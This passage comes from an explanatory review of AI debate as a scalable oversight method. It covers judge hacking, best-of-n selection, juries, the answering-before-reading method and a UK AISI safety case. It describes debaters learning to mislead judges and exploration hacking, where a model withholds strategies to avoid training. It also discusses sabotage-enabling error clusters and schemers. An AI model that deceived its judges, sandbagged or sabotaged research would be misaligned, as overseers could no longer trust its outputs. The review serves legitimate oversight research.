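Kenton and colleagues suggest why their judge held up better than the one in Wells and colleagues' experiment. They point out that the Qwen model in that experiment could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions before training began. They think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model still had to learn both how to solve the problems and how to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and trained all of the model's parameters.

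This is plausible, but the studies differ in other ways too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob also came to dominate, even though the problems were hard. This suggests that limiting Bob's words contributed a good deal to their result. The studies also measured the judge differently. Wells and colleagues reported the share of right verdicts, which can fall sharply just because the judge has become harsher. In the illustration above, it falls by 40 points, while the Matthews coefficient falls only from 0.27 to 0.19.

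Wells and colleagues blame their rules, which gave Bob nothing to gain from honesty and let him speak last. They suggest penalising him when Alice can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Speaking last cannot be enough by itself to ruin the verdicts, because Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. Wells and colleagues present their results as preliminary because the plotted runs used one random seed and one dataset, and because they had put more effort into the prompts for debate than into the prompts for the comparison.

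### Does Bob need to be trained?

Training runs cost a lot, so Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), of Arcadia Alignment, looked for a cheaper stand-in in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*. Best-of-n selection means drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. If a pool holds N answers and k is an answer's rank, with N the best, the chance of selecting it is

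(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and n = 10, the judge's top answer has an 18 per cent chance of being selected, and there is an 89 per cent chance that the selected answer is one of the judge's top ten. The selected answers shift towards those the judge prefers, even though the model never changes.

For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They could then vary how strongly they selected speeches at each stage, favouring high scores for Alice and low scores for Bob. The 28 questions covered computer programs, formal proofs in Lean and coloured-grid puzzles, and the main judge was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters.

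With no critic, selecting programs by the judge's score raised Alice's chance of winning but lowered her accuracy. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised her accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programs and proofs. But choosing the critic's most damaging attacks, rather than the first ones it wrote, made almost no difference to Alice's accuracy on any of the tasks. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving Alice more room to think worked better than debate.

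These results suggest that an opponent is useful but that training him may be unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues, however, call it essential to train Bob together with Alice, because in their preliminary runs a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse.

The difference in methods could explain the disagreement. Training can discover a trick on one question and spread it to thousands of others, which selection cannot do because it works on one question at a time. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than learning to solve them did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. An opponent who never adapts could therefore be enough against a lightly optimised Alice, but fail against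 one who has had thousands of training steps to learn what he overlooks. Gould and colleagues say that a trained critic might start to matter once Alice learns to exploit an untrained one, and that their data are too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

### Incentives that training fails to follow

The theorems describe which strategies earn the most reward, and assume that the debaters find them. Guan and Hou tested this assumption for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on reading questions, and used larger commercial models to answer the leaf questions. They updated Bob at every iteration and Alice at every fifth, in line with the theory that Bob should be updated more often.

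Neither learned much. Bob's accuracy wavered around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate he gave probabilities near one half even though he had the passage in front of him. Alice's reward stayed near or below zero, and her sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou compare this with what the theory assumes:

| The theory assumes | What happened in training |
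|---|---|
| Bob's probabilities are well calibrated | They fluctuated and did not reliably improve |
| Alice's decompositions are stable | Her sub-claims wandered off the topic |
| Each side plays close to its best reply | Alice hardly changed from the original model |
| The oracle is reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

They call the failure structural and say that training does not automatically reach the behaviour that a game's incentives favour. They also say that their results do not refute the theory, and name small models, short debates and limited computing power as likely causes. The third row is a reason for caution about any stronger conclusion, because a model that hardly changed cannot show what a well-trained Alice would do. The setup also departed from the theory, because Bob's training score depended on the oracle's answers to all the sub-claims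 in the debate, not just the last one. The experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to get the protocol running with small models than of how the protocol behaves once it runs.

Kenton and colleagues ran into a related difficulty with much stronger models. They froze Alice and used the true answers to train Bob. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So Bob may still struggle to convince the judge of the truth even when he can recognise it. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first impression too rarely. In ordinary debate training, Bob can earn reward more easily because he is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even when the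 solution is correct.

A lenient judge can also slow training without changing which behaviour earns the most reward. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) started with a critic that habitually went along with false answers on one subject, although it could answer those questions correctly when asked directly. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, using judges that differed in how often they let the habit pass. Honesty remained the best strategy under every judge, but the habit faded more slowly when the judge was more lenient. Even under a judge that never let the habit pass, the critic still caught fewer lies on that subject at the end of training than a critic that had started without the habit.

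In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues trained both debaters under instructions to answer badly on one subject. Accuracy recovered more slowly on that subject than on the others, and longer debates slowed it further. The judges usually penalised the bad answers, and the judges' strength made little difference. The main problem was that what the debaters learned on other subjects stopped carrying over to the affected one. When the researchers made that subject half of the training questions instead of about 14 per cent, accuracy on it recovered as fast as on the others. They knew which subject to increase because they had planted the problem themselves.

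## Ways to protect the verdict from the judge's errors

Training rewards debaters for finding the judge's errors, so a remedy has to work even when debaters look for its gaps. Kenton and colleagues limited the debaters' words. Developers can also change the rules, the judge, or how people use the verdict.

### Letting Bob overrule some of the judge's answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Geoffrey Irving's 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposes a change to the debate rules. Irving writes the judge as a function H: X → ΔY, from questions in X to probability distributions over answers in Y. M is again the full procedure whose result debate tries to reproduce, since running M itself would take too many resources.

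A developer then has to show that "M(H) is safe". M has access only to H's answers, so it must query H often enough to correct for noise. Where H is consistently wrong, M must find a different question that settles the same point.

In practice, a developer is more likely to have a procedure N that would be safe only if the judge made no errors, or only random ones. Irving suggests assuming that the judge's errors are few, without assuming anything about where they are. Formally, H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ. Bob then gets a new power:

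1. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks every possible question as accepted or rejected.
2. Whenever the protocol puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes.
3. R may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

If Alice's claim is false, Bob can reject exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and fill in the right answers. N then works from correct answers, and Alice loses. This power makes true claims harder to defend, because a dishonest Bob can also replace the judge's right answers with wrong ones. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that still works no matter which ε-fraction of the questions are answered wrongly.

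In the research-paper debate, as calculated earlier, overturning a true claim takes at least 4,913 wrong leaves out of 970,299. Suppose μ gives every leaf equal weight and ε is 0.2 per cent. The judge may be wrong about 1,940 leaves and Bob may corrupt another 1,940, but the total of 3,880 is too few to overturn the claim. If ε is 0.3 per cent, the total could reach about 5,800, and a truthful Alice could lose. If the claim instead needs every leaf to be true, she loses if Bob may reject even one.

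The choice of μ matters even more. Suppose μ is uniform over a billion questions of the kind people normally receive. The leaves of this debate make up less than 0.1 per cent of them in total, so if ε is 0.2 per cent, Bob could reject the entire tree. Basing μ on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge would avoid this, but ε might then have to be large, because the debaters have had a whole training run to find the judge's errors.

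Bob also can't write R down, because it has to cover every possible question, so Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The protocol asks Cliff whether he rejects a question and resets him after each reply so that he can't adapt. It can check whether he rejects too many by sampling questions from μ, which requires no human judgement. But Cliff has to predict which of the judge's errors will matter before the debate begins. Choosing the rejections during the debate might help, but Irving does not know how to do this, because the same question to the judge can appear in different branches of the tree.

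Readers asked how anyone could set ε when so many questions have no known answer. Irving suggested spending more resources to get better answers to some of them, or raising ε until the protocol stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, though he didn't think the second option was great. That option gives about as much protection as possible while the protocol remains useful, but it doesn't show that the judge's error rate is below ε.

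### Separating a harsh judge from an undiscerning one

Any assumption about how often people err needs measurements behind it, and the share of right verdicts is a crude one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates how well somebody can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. One proposal for debates with human judges asks them to rate every sub-claim, as well as to name a winner, and then computes

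d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true sub-claims that the judge accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false ones. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge who accepts true and false sub-claims equally often has a d′ of 0.

In the earlier illustration, the share of right verdicts fell from 85 to 45 per cent after Bob learned to bluff, but d′ stayed at 1.03. Bob made the judge less willing to say yes without making it worse at telling right from wrong. A developer who knew this could try lowering the judge's threshold for saying yes, which would not help a judge whose d′ had collapsed.

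A companion measure, meta-d′, shows how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It would have flagged the detective debates, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

The same proposal adds a third model, trained on data from psychology experiments, to flag or block sub-claims that are likely to exploit a known bias. Whether a model can detect these in a long argument is an open question, and each false alarm would keep an honest point from the judge. The measurements are also limited because they require sub-claims whose truth is already known, and because they are averages. A judge with an excellent d′ can still get one kind of leaf wrong every time, and a trained debater can exploit that error to win.

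### Juries

UK AISI treats fallible judges as a problem of mechanism design, which means designing rules that lead to good outcomes despite the participants' limitations. It hopes to use tools such as the wisdom of crowds and group deliberation. The mathematics of crowds goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than one voter if each is right more than half the time.

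For seven independent judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

C(7,4) p⁴(1 − p)³ + C(7,5) p⁵(1 − p)² + C(7,6) p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷,

where C(7,4) = 35 counts the ways to choose four judges out of seven, and so on. At p = 0.7 the terms are 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082, so the jury is right 87 per cent of the time. At p = 0.45 they add up to only 0.39, and the jury does worse than any of its members.

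A jury can do something that repeated questions to one person can't. If everybody has blind spots but they differ from person to person, an error that is systematic for each juror looks random across the jury, and voting removes much of it. Blind spots that the jurors share are another matter. Suppose each juror is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but one question in five touches a misconception that most people hold:

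| Questions | One juror is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80 per cent of questions) | 80% | 97% |
| Touching the misconception (20 per cent) | 30% | 13% |
| All | 70% | 80% |

The correlation between two jurors' errors is only 0.19 here, yet the jury is right 80 per cent of the time instead of the 87 per cent it would reach if their errors were independent. Adding more jurors would not raise that figure much. In the middle row, where Alice or Bob can steer every debate to the misconception, replacing one judge with seven lowers the chance of a right verdict from 30 to 13 per cent.

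In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial defence against debaters who steer towards a judge's blind spots. He says it helps when jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but can amplify an error that they share. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that diverse juries could reduce the risk, but leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse jurors should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether to mix people with models.

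Most of the protection in the example above comes from diversity among the jurors. If three of the seven don't share the misconception and are right 80 per cent of the time on those questions too, the majority is right 53 per cent of the time instead of 13. But someone has to know which misconception matters to recruit people without it, and the debaters may find one that nobody screened for.

Language models' errors are often too similar for a panel to improve much on a single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) compares single small models with panels at deciding whether an answer is correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time, and the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 per cent of the time. Three judges of that quality with independent errors would have reached about 97 per cent, but the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. A panel of judges with different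 weaknesses might do better, but choosing one requires knowing in advance which questions each judge gets wrong. None of the groups whose members discussed the answers did better than its strongest member.

Training makes the errors that judges share more harmful. In Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own answers, a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55 per cent of the resulting errors. Those errors also fooled other model families, so judges from different developers may still make the same mistakes.

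Letting jurors talk can add conformity to any biases they share, as it did in Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models. In panels of seven different models, however, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer less often than a wrong one (11.1 against 27.8 per cent). These judges also had different demographic personas, so either the mix of models or the personas could explain the result. Carro and colleagues did not test a simple vote among diverse models, the arrangement closest to Condorcet's.

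### Answering before reading

Zhou found that requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before assessing a proposed one helped far more than adding judges. A judge that sees a proposed answer tends to rate how plausible it looks, but with its own answer it can compare the two. In Zhou's school mathematics problems, this change cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted from 71.9 to 1.2 per cent. When Zhou used this judge as the source of reward during training, false acceptances stayed at zero, so the model never learned to write convincing errors.

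The change addresses errors that come from the presentation, where the judge anchors on the proposed answer or is persuaded by a fluent derivation. It doesn't correct errors in the judge's own knowledge, so it helps least when the judge can't solve the problem.

In a simple model of this limit, the judge accepts Alice's answer only if it matches the judge's own. A correct answer then wins with probability s, the chance that the judge solves the problem, and a particular wrong answer wins with probability w, the chance that the judge makes the same mistake. On an easy sum, s might be 0.9 and w 0.02, so Alice does best by answering correctly. On a hard problem with a tempting mistake, s might be 0.1 and w 0.4, so training teaches Alice to give the wrong answer even if she could have solved the problem. On a yes-or-no question, w is 1 − s, so the method rewards the truth only if the judge would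 be right more than half the time without help.

This restriction is serious because debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone. The human judges in the science debates also answered before reading, but they could revise their answers. Holding them to their first answers would have eliminated everything they gained from the debate.

The method suits the end of a decomposition better than the beginning, because the judge is supposed to be able to answer a leaf. A judge who answers the leaf before learning which debater the answer would favour comes closer to the oracle in the proofs. The gpt-oss judge approved a faulty program even though Bob had named the input on which it failed. It might have caught the error if it had first had to work out the correct output for that input and what the program printed. Changing the order of the steps would not help a judge who believes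 that only random samples are valid and has to answer a leaf about a study that sampled another way.

### A safety case that allows for some error

None of these measures removes systematic error, so a developer may have to show that the remaining errors can do little damage. Buhl and colleagues sketched such an argument for UK AISI in the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

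The setting is an AI company that uses a model for its own research. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, does what would take people one or two weeks, sends back something like a research paper, and then has its surroundings reset. The questions exclude value judgements, and the sketch assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman. The developer has to defend four claims:

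1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play in the game as a whole.
2. When they play like that, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate doesn't rise during use, because debate training continues on the system's new outputs.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

(This ε counts the system's mistakes, whereas Irving's counts the judge's.) The claims rest on assumptions with very uneven support:

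| Assumption | Evidence that would support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the final questions reliably enough | Trial debates with known answers, and tests for known biases | Results in mathematics may not carry over, some biases are unknown, and nobody knows how little error is little enough |
| The model standing in for people judges as they would | Tests showing that it lacks the ability to deceive | The tests may not work for more capable judges |
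| The debaters have not held back strong moves | Searches that find no large gains left | No robust method exists |
| Small inaccuracies don't change the result | Buhl and colleagues leave this blank | A way to show it for real questions |
| A few errors can't do great harm | Threat modelling, and a count of the harmful actions needed | The system may improve during use or coordinate across runs |

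The third assumption concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Bob might know a good objection but never raise it because he doesn't want people to learn about it. The reward curve would then flatten as if training had finished. One test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. The evidence is weaker if Bob is also holding back, which is plausible when both are copies of one model. Another test is to draw many answers from a model the developers trust and measure how much reward the best one would have earned.

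Assurance that a debater explores thoroughly is useful only to the extent that the judge is accurate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration does not necessarily improve results when the reward is bad. A debater that explores thoroughly will find any exploitable weakness in the judge, so the third assumption in the table is useful only if the first holds.

The case for low stakes also depends on whether the judge's errors cluster. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and sabotaging the research takes ten bad actions. If errors were independent, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more. But the same average is compatible with 100 bad actions in one run out of every hundred. A blind spot in the judge makes such clusters more likely, because it lets the same kind of error through whenever it comes up. Buhl and colleagues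 assume the worst about each error, as if the system were a skilled schemer, but the case also depends on how many errors occur in a single run, which can't be determined from an average rate.

Their extra check on the final paper has a similar weakness. A version of the model trained to find faults debates the paper n times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a flaw, five debates would all miss it in about one of every 400 flawed papers. But if the judge can't recognise that kind of flaw, the paper passes all five.

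Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They expect that human judges can do better with improved tools, more careful selection, and rules that let debaters block questions people tend to get wrong. Irving's rejection rule is based on this last idea.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on much stronger systems

Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, disagreed about how far such methods could extend in a 90-minute debate on scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026, according to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026). Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the problem of aligning systems much more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or any close to them. Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

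The results on debate partly support both Irving and Yudkowsky. They support Irving because the proofs don't require the judge to improve as the debaters do, and Li and colleagues' proof holds even against a dishonest Alice with unlimited computing power. But the proofs assume the judge's answers are correct, and a stronger debater can search more thoroughly for cases where they aren't, which supports Yudkowsky.

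The safety case doesn't settle the matter, because Irving and coauthors limited it to systems that are not extremely superhuman and to settings where a few errors do little harm. For higher stakes, they have two tentative hopes. One is that debating many candidate actions before the system takes any of them would reduce the harm from a bad one. The other is that people err less on more serious matters, which would leave mostly trivial errors. The second seems plausible for mistakes people make on their own, but much less so for mistakes that a capable opponent has searched for.
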